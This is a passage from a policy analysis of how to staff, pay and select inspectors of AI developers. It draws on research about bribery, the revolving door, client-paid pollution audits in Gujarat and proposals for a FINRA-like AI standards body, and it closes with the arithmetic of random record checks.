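High pay might also reduce corruption by making officials feel that it is less fair to cheat people poorer than themselves. Abbink (2002), in *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption*, tested this with a version of the bribery game he used to study rotation. Twenty-four pairs of firms and officials played 30 rounds. Each favour to a firm took 4 talers from each of 12 other participants, who were doing useful work in the laboratory. These workers earned much less than the officials in half the sessions and much more in the other half.

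How well off the workers were made almost no difference. Officials did the favour in 34 per cent of rounds when the workers were poorer and in 36 per cent when they were richer, and firms' average offers were nearly the same. With only 12 pairs in each condition, Abbink could have missed a moderate effect. Officials' pay was the same in both conditions, so the experiment did not test whether the fear of losing a good salary prevents bribery. But it gives an agency no reason to expect that a pay rise will make inspectors honest out of a sense of fairness if they run no risk of being caught.

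### Paying enough to recruit experts

Recruitment needs a different calculation, based on what the expert could earn elsewhere. Suppose an engineer who can read the training records of a large AI model could earn $600,000 a year at a developer, and the government offers her $200,000. She may accept out of public spirit, but the premium, w − w₀, would be −$400,000, so dismissal would raise her income if a developer were still willing to hire her. The threat of dismissal would then not deter her from taking bribes, and the agency would have to rely on her conscience and on criminal penalties.

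Reducing what she could earn after a dismissal for corruption would cost less than tripling her salary. If a public register of such dismissals, or a ban on working for any regulated company, limited her to jobs that paid $100,000, then w₀ in the formula would be $100,000. If four in five corrupt inspectors were caught, a salary of about $260,000 would then deter her from taking a $1 million bribe, though it may not be enough to recruit her.

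Higher pay attracts more applicants, but the new ones may differ from those who would have applied for less. In Olken's model of recruitment, somebody applies if the salary exceeds what she could earn elsewhere minus the value she places on public service. For example, one engineer might be able to earn $300,000 elsewhere and be willing to give up $150,000 of it to do useful work, while another could earn $600,000 but would give up only $50,000. At a salary of $200,000, only the first applies. At $560,000 both do, and the second may be more skilled but less dedicated. If the most skilled people are also the most dedicated, a smaller pay rise would attract them, and the agency would gain both skill and dedication.

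Olken assumes that the employer chooses at random among applicants. A real agency can interview them, examine their finances and ask former colleagues about them, so a larger pool is less of a risk. But skill is easier to assess than honesty, which is a reason to spend some of the money on vetting.

The best evidence on recruitment comes from Brazilian town councils, where the legal limit on salaries jumps when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Ferraz and Finan used these jumps to compare similar towns with different pay. Olken and Pande report that a 20 per cent rise in salary increased councillors' average schooling by only 0.2 years and their experience by only 0.05 terms, but increased the number of bills they submitted by 25 per cent. Ferraz and Finan did not examine corruption. Nearly all the councillors worked part-time, and their salaries were a small fraction of what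 AI specialists can earn, so the figures are a poor guide to how many specialists a pay rise would attract. They suggest, however, that higher pay may lead an agency's existing staff to do more work.

An agency tied to the ordinary civil-service scale cannot offer $560,000, or perhaps even $260,000. A legislature could exempt a limited number of technical posts and let the agency set their pay by comparison with the industry. Governments have paid regulators more when supervision seemed important enough. US regulators' salaries rose dramatically under President Obama, according to the Cato Institute's proposal. Exemptions cause trouble inside an agency, because a new engineer may earn more than the director and far more than the investigator beside her. If only the engineer receives the higher salary, a company could try to bribe the investigator, who has little to lose.

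### When a report is worth billions

No salary could match what some reports are worth to a large company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion, and a report that its new model is unsafe would reduce that by 1 per cent. A favourable report is worth $5 billion to the developer's shareholders. If they offered the inspector all of that, deterring her would take a salary premium of about $3.2 billion a year for ten years if one corrupt inspector in five were caught, and about $810 million a year if four in five were. Even if she were certain to lose her job, the premium would have to be nearly $650 million a year, unless the state could also recover the bribe.

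Officials who take bribes have usually accepted far less than their decisions were worth to the people bribing them. The Gulf supervisor who wrote the salvage letter had accepted gifts worth less than 1/13,000 of the insurance claim it supported. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police in the 1990s, kept records of the bribes he paid to secure support for the government. Olken and Pande report that he paid politicians between $3,000 and $50,000 a month and judges similar amounts, although one television station received as much as $1.5 million. A premium of $160,000 a year could therefore deter inspectors from taking many of the bribes that companies are likely to try first, though not the largest bribe a company could afford.

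Penalties on the company can deter the largest bribes more effectively than the inspector's pay can. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, if investigators uncover one bribe in five, a $5 billion favour is no longer worth buying once the combined penalties reach $25 billion. No inspector could pay that, but it is 5 per cent of the company's value. The penalties deter bribery only if the company believes that a government would impose them on one of its most important firms.

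Back-checks and every team member's right to report alone also give a company less reason to bribe any one inspector. Even with these safeguards, a company can hint that it will hire her later at $900,000 a year. That raises her next-best wage and can wipe out the premium in her inspector's pay, even if the company pays her nothing while she is an inspector.

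## Inspectors who later work for the companies they inspected

Investigators can look for the agreement and payment behind an ordinary bribe, but the prospect of a future job can influence an inspector without either. If people in the field know that a laboratory hires inspectors it has got on well with, an inspector can work out that a harsh report might hurt her chances of a job there. If the laboratory hires her years later, it pays her a salary for real work, so her bank records look normal. She may not know whether the prospect of the job affected her judgement.

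The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, which critics call the revolving door, could make inspectors more lenient or stricter. Suppose a job at a laboratory would pay an inspector $100,000 a year more than her current one for ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the extra pay is worth about $770,000 today. If closing the laboratory would cut her chance of getting the job from 30 to 10 per cent, she would lose 0.2 × $770,000, or about $154,000, in expected pay. But if the laboratory wants someone who can find faults before the next inspector does, a thorough report might raise her chance from 30 to 40 per cent, an expected gain of about $77,000.

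Much therefore depends on why companies hire former inspectors. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out two hypotheses. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, companies want people with influence at the agency, so staff are lenient to win the companies' favour. Under the human capital hypothesis, companies want expertise, so staff enforce the rules vigorously to develop and demonstrate it.

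### Evidence from patents, securities law and banking

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent. Many leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions to the examiners' later employers. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, compared with an average grant rate of 63 per cent. The 8.5-point estimate allows for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they liked.

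Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them. They granted patents at a rate about 5 percentage points higher to firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, where they might plausibly have applied for jobs too. This suggests that the leniency did not arise only because examiners joined firms whose work they already admired. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

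These results support the idea of a delayed bribe, although Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same results as an explicit deal. Like an inspector, a patent examiner makes technical decisions about a firm that knows her name, and her supervisor usually approves them with little checking. However, she works from documents, and her mistakes rarely endanger anyone. The leniency towards possible employers makes rotation less useful, because moving an inspector to another laboratory doesn't help if she would like to work there too.

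Credit-rating analysts are closer to inspectors in one respect, since some later join the companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), who found that analysts rated their future employers higher, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, seem to behave differently. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. As a group, those who left had won more money than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher or more lenient.

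The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined firms at the 75th percentile for this work had won 28 per cent more in damages than those who joined firms with a typical amount of it. They were also 6.8 per cent more likely to have had a case lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to have charged the chief executive personally. This supports the human capital hypothesis. Lawyers based in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency. Contacts are probably most valuable in those jobs. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

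The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, but the most valuable favour would be not to file any. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. This gap matters a great deal for inspection, because a lenient inspector mostly leaves violations out of her report. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC also get more work when the agency is aggressive, whereas a laboratory gains no business from an inspector who closes it and may hold the closure against her.

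Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found that slightly more staff left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. They reasoned that fewer would have left at those times if being lenient helped them get jobs there. They suggest that people join regulators to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. If so, regulators might favour needlessly complicated rules, but they would have no reason to be lax.

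Bank examination resembles facility inspection more than patents or litigation do, because examiners visit the bank and grade its condition. But some of the CVs in the study belong to people who never examined a bank, and the study counts departures without assessing anyone's decisions. Banks in trouble with their regulator need staff who understand the rules, so they might hire more former regulators even if they picked those who had been lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve".

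*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that the effect varies between agencies. The patent study is probably the best evidence for inspectors, because it compares how the same person treated different firms, and because a wrongly granted patent, like a missed violation, attracts little attention at the time. Lawyers who win a large case, by contrast, show their skill in public.

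### The rules for nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The NRC (2021) tells departing staff that they can work for anyone, including a company that holds a nuclear licence. The law restricts only what they do for the new employer. Senior bank examiners, by contrast, may not take certain jobs for a year after they leave. The table summarises both sets of rules.

| Former official | What she may not do | For how long |
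|---|---|---|
| Any NRC employee | Try to influence the government for someone else on a specific case she worked on | Life |
| NRC supervisor | The same, for cases pending under her authority in her last year | Two years |
| Senior NRC official | Try to influence the NRC for someone else on any matter | One year |
| Senior bank examiner | Accept pay from a bank she was in charge of examining, or from its parent company | One year |

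The NRC's *Post-Employment Restrictions* lists inspections and enforcement actions among the specific cases, but the restrictions allow "behind-the-scenes" work. An inspector who reported a cracked pipe could apparently join the plant the following week and help write its reply, as long as a colleague dealt with the NRC. These rules make it harder for former staff to exploit their contacts but do almost nothing about an inspector who was lenient in order to get the job.

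The bank rule addresses that problem, but only narrowly. The version for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), in eCFR's *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005), covers only examiners who had continuing, lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year at the agency. An examiner who hands over the bank eleven months before she resigns can join it immediately, as can a junior member of her team. The rule also lets examiners go straight to a rival bank. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry of up to five years, or both, and the agency's head can waive the restriction. Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) extends the same restriction to examiners at the Federal Reserve Banks.

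### What each remedy costs in recruits

A short cooling-off period, such as the banks' one-year wait, reduces the temptation only a little. In the laboratory example, the inspector would lose one of her ten years of higher pay, so the job would be worth about an eighth less to her. A five-year wait would cut its value by more than half. But even a short wait may discourage the company from offering her the job, because it usually has a vacancy to fill now. The wait also gives her inside knowledge time to go out of date. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* raises the concern that former regulators may use such knowledge to help a new employer.

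A cooling-off period will deter some good candidates from applying. Tabakovic and Wollmann give this as a reason not to treat their findings as a case for such periods, and add that the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder. Paying inspectors during the wait would remove much of the deterrent. If inspectors stay for five years on average and then receive a year's salary, the agency's salary bill rises by a fifth. The agency could save some of that by having them spend the year training recruits, away from any facility they might join.

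A ban on job talks with a company under inspection deters few recruits, because it only delays an application. The NRC's *Job Seeking* rules require an employee to hand over any assignment involving a company before she approaches it about a job. This would have stopped the Gulf inspector from discussing a salary while he was inspecting his future employer's platforms. But a resident inspector has only one plant, so he would have to leave his post and tell his managers why. He may prefer to wait and say nothing, and rules about negotiations don't cover an inspector who is only hoping for an offer.

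Disclosure deters even fewer candidates. The SEC requires former employees to file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. An inspection agency could go further by publishing where its former inspectors go to work and ordering a back-check of each one's recent reports on her new employer. The original reports alone would rarely show whether she had favored the company, just as the Gulf inspector's four clean reports did not.

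Inspectors may also find it harder to be strict with a former colleague who now works for the company, even if she was honest as an inspector. The NRC's inspection manual warns that friendships with a company's staff, including any former NRC employees, can create conflicts of interest.

A good career inside the inspectorate reduces the need for these restrictions. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Staff with postgraduate degrees left about two years sooner than others. Senior technical posts would let a good engineer gain rank and pay without becoming a manager or leaving. But someone who has spent twenty years in an inspectorate may no longer know how the best laboratories work.

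### Movement between AI developers, evaluators and government

People who can assess the most capable AI models have few possible employers and move between them. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, left for its rival Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Her new manager, Jan Leike, had also led safety research at OpenAI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). Several economists and philosophers have also left universities for AI companies.

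Hashim compares these moves to the revolving door because they turn potential critics into employees, though none of the moves is evidence of leniency. Hashim also suggests that access to unreleased technology may tempt experts even more than money. If so, a government inspectorate that can't match the companies' pay could still compete for experts by offering them a close look at several companies' models.

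Embedded evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For an evaluator who would like to work at OpenAI, the assignment could serve as a job interview. OpenAI also approves each team member in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even an evaluator who doesn't want a job there therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if she hopes for another assignment.

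Shares create a more immediate conflict. Suppose an evaluator used to work for a developer and still owns $3 million of its stock. A report that lowers the company's value by 1 per cent costs her $30,000 at once. She should sell the shares or leave that assessment to someone else. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be harder to justify. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and their colleagues.

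Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has made the strictest proposal, a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated. Amit Seru, one of the researchers behind the CV study, told PBS that people are wrong to think fixing the revolving door would make regulation work well. A further objection for AI is that a strict ban would leave no competent inspectors.

Suppose a country has 200 people who can judge a leading model's training records, and 150 of them already work for its five developers. The government needs 20 inspectors. If it bans inspectors for life from working for any developer, the other 50 would have to give up most of the jobs in their field to join. If one in ten accepts, the government has five inspectors, some of whom may be people no developer wanted. If the ban lasts two years and covers only the developer they inspected, perhaps half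 would accept, or about 25 people. These numbers are invented, but the objection that bans deter recruits is much stronger against a broad lifetime ban than against a short, narrow one.

A narrow ban rules out more jobs if inspectors rotate, because someone who has inspected all five developers can't join any of them. The ban works better with a permanent team at each company. An inspector who has spent five years on one developer and can't work there for two years afterwards has less reason to please it, and she may impress its rivals by being thorough.

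Those rivals may also want her for what she knows about their competitor. AI companies already fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two visiting researchers in that pilot used devices that never left OpenAI's premises, but they could still remember what they saw. If an inspector had to take six months' paid leave before joining any other developer, some of her knowledge would go out of date, because the companies replace their models so often. Paying for that leave would also be a much smaller loss than having her turn down the inspector's job because of a lifetime ban.

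## Who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector who hopes to work for a laboratory one day may still be strict with it, but a private auditor whom the laboratory hires each year risks losing next year's fee if she writes a harsh report. Client-paid audits like this are normal in company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets. The inspected firm hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

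Client-paid audits become lenient even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 100 laboratories need a yearly audit. Half start with strict auditors, who fail 40 per cent of the laboratories they audit, and half with lenient ones, who fail 10 per cent. A laboratory keeps an auditor who passes it and replaces one who fails it, choosing the new one at random. In the first year the strict auditors lose 20 clients and the lenient ones lose 5. These 25 laboratories divide evenly between strict and lenient auditors, which leaves the strict auditors with 42 or 43 clients. After five years they have 27, and the number eventually settles at 20. By then the share of laboratories that fail has dropped from 25 to 16 per cent, although no laboratory has become safer.

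The drift is faster if laboratories ask each other which auditors are lenient. Price competition makes it worse, because an auditor who skips some of the measurements can charge less than one who takes them all.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had an audit market of this kind. In 1995 farmers took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The High Court then required highly polluting factories to have a yearly private audit as well as government inspections. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

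The board had tight formal control over the auditors. It recertified each team every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Plants had to rotate auditors, because no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant also chose the next auditor.

The prices plants paid for audits suggest that these rules achieved little. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was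 not following up on them.

### The experiment

In 2009 the board let Duflo and colleagues test a different system on the 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
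2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, returning unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' fees depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

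The colleges did not compete with the auditors they checked, because the rules assigned the colleges to a different class of plant. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where a plant would appear to comply without seeming suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

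| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 56 per cent of the back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced these false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, so some auditors evidently continued to invent figures.

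Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the whole experiment and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The same firms reported differently when the plant was no longer their client, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

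About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, obscures this difference by reporting a single 28 per cent reduction for air and water pollutants together. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

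The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times. Plants just over the limit had little reason to clean up, however accurate their audits became. A laboratory would presumably behave the same way if its regulator punished only the worst violations.

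Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive.

### The four parts together

The experiment tested the four parts as one package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at plants under the old system also became more accurate at those plants, which suggests that the risk of being found out matters by itself.

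The parts of the new system probably depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts clients even with occasional back-checks. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody repeats their readings, a plant can pay its auditor secretly. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor has to leave some readings out. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new system, but doing the work properly cost around 26,000 more than skipping it.

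Gujarat adopted only some of the package. In 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academics, but it needed the court's permission and did not introduce the changes until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits which plant. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that auditors would also have their work double-checked. But in 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still checking the reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the readings. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thought shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

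The results may not apply to the system Gujarat has used since 2015, because back-checks may have produced much of the improvement. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but still let plants certify themselves in 2019. India's 2025 national rules provide for randomly assigned auditors to supplement regulators' own monitoring, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

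### Back-checks on research

Research is harder to back-check than pollution. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but two competent biologists may honestly disagree about whether an experiment was too dangerous. An accuracy bonus would then encourage the first biologist to guess what the second will say. Accuracy bonuses, like rewards for reported violations, therefore suit only findings that a second inspector can verify.

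The rate of back-checks also has to be higher when there are few reports. If 20 per cent of reports are back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports a year has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked, while an auditor who writes one false report a year about a single AI company has only a 20 per cent chance. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a government could afford to back-check every report on the most serious risks.

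### Banks that chose their supervisor

Public regulators can have the same weakness as private auditors if firms can choose their regulator. Before 2008, a US mortgage lender could operate as a national bank, under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or as a savings institution, under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Both agencies depended on fees from the institutions they supervised. A lender that disliked its supervisor could change its legal form and pay its fees to another agency.

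Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, switched regulators in March 2007, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision also supervised Washington Mutual, which provided roughly an eighth of the office's revenue and in September 2008 became the largest bank failure in US history. An examiner at an agency funded by the banks it supervises gains nothing personally by being lenient. But if the agency has a budget of $200 million and she drives away a bank that pays $25 million of it, some of her colleagues may lose their jobs.

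It is hard to say how much this competition contributed to the financial crisis. Banks with other supervisors also failed or needed rescuing, and many risky mortgages came from lenders that no federal bank supervisor examined. Congress nevertheless abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010 and made it harder for troubled banks to switch supervisors.

### Private verifiers for AI developers

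Several proposals for overseeing AI would give developers a similar choice. The government would set a required level of safety and license private organisations to verify that developers meet it. These verifiers would compete for the developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this a regulatory market. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, has argued for a version he calls private governance, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticises these proposals.

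The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, instead offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A developer that disliked its verifier's report could hire another when the contract ended, much as plants did in Gujarat. Supporters can answer that the government would withdraw the licence of a verifier that became too lenient, but this protects the public only if the government can tell a good audit from a bad one. Gujarat's auditors also needed certification, and the threat of losing it did little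 while nobody repeated their measurements.

Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, models this problem mathematically with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Good auditors can detect unsafe work but have higher costs, while poor ones detect nothing. The government can't tell them apart, so paying every auditor the same subsidy only makes it profitable to be a poor one. Paying for each violation found also fails, because companies in the model see how good their auditor is before deciding how safely to work. Companies with a good auditor work safely, so the auditor finds no violations to be paid for.

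Bova recommends paying auditors unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe work they should have caught. This resembles Gujarat's accuracy bonus, which rewarded auditors for being right rather than for finding violations. Bova's scheme also requires the government to monitor AI companies well enough to discover what the auditors missed. The results of Bova's model were weaker with only 10 AI companies, which is closer to the real number of leading developers.

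AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it. This is a better incentive than a certification fee, but it is limited by what an insurer can pay. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss. Insurers would also compete for the same few developers, so one that demanded expensive precautions could lose a client to a less demanding rival.

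### The brokerage model

A developer can't shop for a lenient verifier if there is only one. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for the most capable AI models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerages and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but passing could later be required to sell a model in the United States.

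That week the White House was already reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but the funding was undecided and President Trump had not yet seen the plan, according to unnamed sources cited in Claims Journal.

Under Hassabis's proposal, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the testing body's board, and most of its money would come from industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer that fails a compulsory test can't switch to another tester the way a company could switch rating agencies. During the voluntary stage, however, a developer can stop submitting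 its models, so the body would have reason to be lenient in its first years, when it is setting its standards.

Even a compulsory body would depend on the industry as a whole. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms. The post also cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. This is a worrying record for such lucrative work, but it covers only one part of FINRA's job, and a publicly funded regulator might not have sanctioned more.

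Who writes the tests may matter as much as who pays. Hassabis would have the standards body consult developers on its first tests and only "eventually" create secret tests of its own. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them safely without making it safe in other ways. Tech Trenches calls for independent tests from the first day and public funding for the body. Nguyen and colleagues would accept industry money for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe, and would have public-interest institutions do the evaluations. They would also tie a developer's funding to access to its models for several years at a time, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

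Mark Thomas, who had proposed the brokerage model in April, gives the most detailed version of it in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). He would give independent governors a two- or three-seat majority on the board, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Only the board could remove its members. A federal agency would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and examine and sanction the body. The agency could also punish developers directly if the body failed to. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any single developer.

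Thomas's method of choosing the independent governors weakens their majority. A candidate would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones, so on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas intends this to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also tend to favor lenient ones, just as plants favored lenient auditors when they chose their own. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but could not appoint one over the industry's objection.

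| Arrangement | Who selects the inspector | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Gujarat audits | The plant | The plant | The plant; the board could strike off an auditor | The board, in principle |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | The board could strike off an auditor | Engineering colleges |
| Licensed AI verifiers | The developer | The developer | The developer; the government could withdraw the licence | Government overseers |
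| Hassabis's standards body | No choice, as there is one body | Mostly industry | Developers can withdraw while it is voluntary | Undecided, under federal oversight |
| Thomas's version | No choice, as there is one body | Computing providers | The board can remove its own members | Federal agency |

### Expertise and speed

Supporters of private oversight argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the developers do, and are too slow to update rules that soon become outdated. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Congress could let a public agency pay that much and write rules more quickly, but he points out that it has never done so, although it has repeatedly given such freedom to supervised private bodies in futures trading, electricity and horse racing. He adds that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies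 at will, so a private board may be better protected from political pressure.

These reasons support employing private experts, but not letting developers choose them. Gujarat's auditors were private firms with the same skills under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when someone other than the audited company assigned and paid them. A government could license private AI verifiers, assign them by random draw and pay them from a common fund. The draw would take no longer than a developer's own search for a verifier. The government would still need some experts of its own to license the verifiers and back-check their reports, but fewer than if it did every audit itself.

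The shortage of qualified verifiers would make random assignment less effective than in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms were available each year. With only a few verifiers, yearly draws would have the same drawbacks as rotating specialist inspectors too often. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to understand a client. A verifier might therefore serve a single three-year term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew.

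A developer would have a legitimate reason to reject a verifier with financial ties to a rival. But an office independent of both should decide whether the objection is justified. Otherwise, a developer could keep objecting until the draw produced a verifier it liked.

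## How many inspectors a facility needs

A government that chooses and pays its own inspectors still has to decide how many to employ. The number depends on what the inspectors are looking for, so a laboratory ten times as large may not need ten times as many.

### Random checks

Suppose a share v of a laboratory's records hides a violation, such as an experiment more dangerous than the one the laboratory declared. An inspector picks k records at random and compares each with the samples, the notebooks and what the staff remember. The chance that one check finds nothing is 1 − v, so the chance that all k find nothing is (1 − v)^k. She finds at least one violation with probability

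1 − (1 − v)^k

If 1 per cent of the records contain a violation, an inspector who checks 100 records has a 63 per cent chance of finding one. The chance rises to 87 per cent with 200 checks and 95 per cent with 300. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes 3/v checks, where v is the share of records that contain a violation. That is about 60 checks if v is 5 per cent and about 3,000 if v is 0.1 per cent.

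The formula does not include the total number of records. The total has a noticeable effect only in a small facility, where an inspector who never checks the same record twice gradually uses up those with no violation. The table gives the number of checks needed for 95 per cent confidence when 1 per cent of records hide a violation.

| Records | Records that hide a violation | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
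| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

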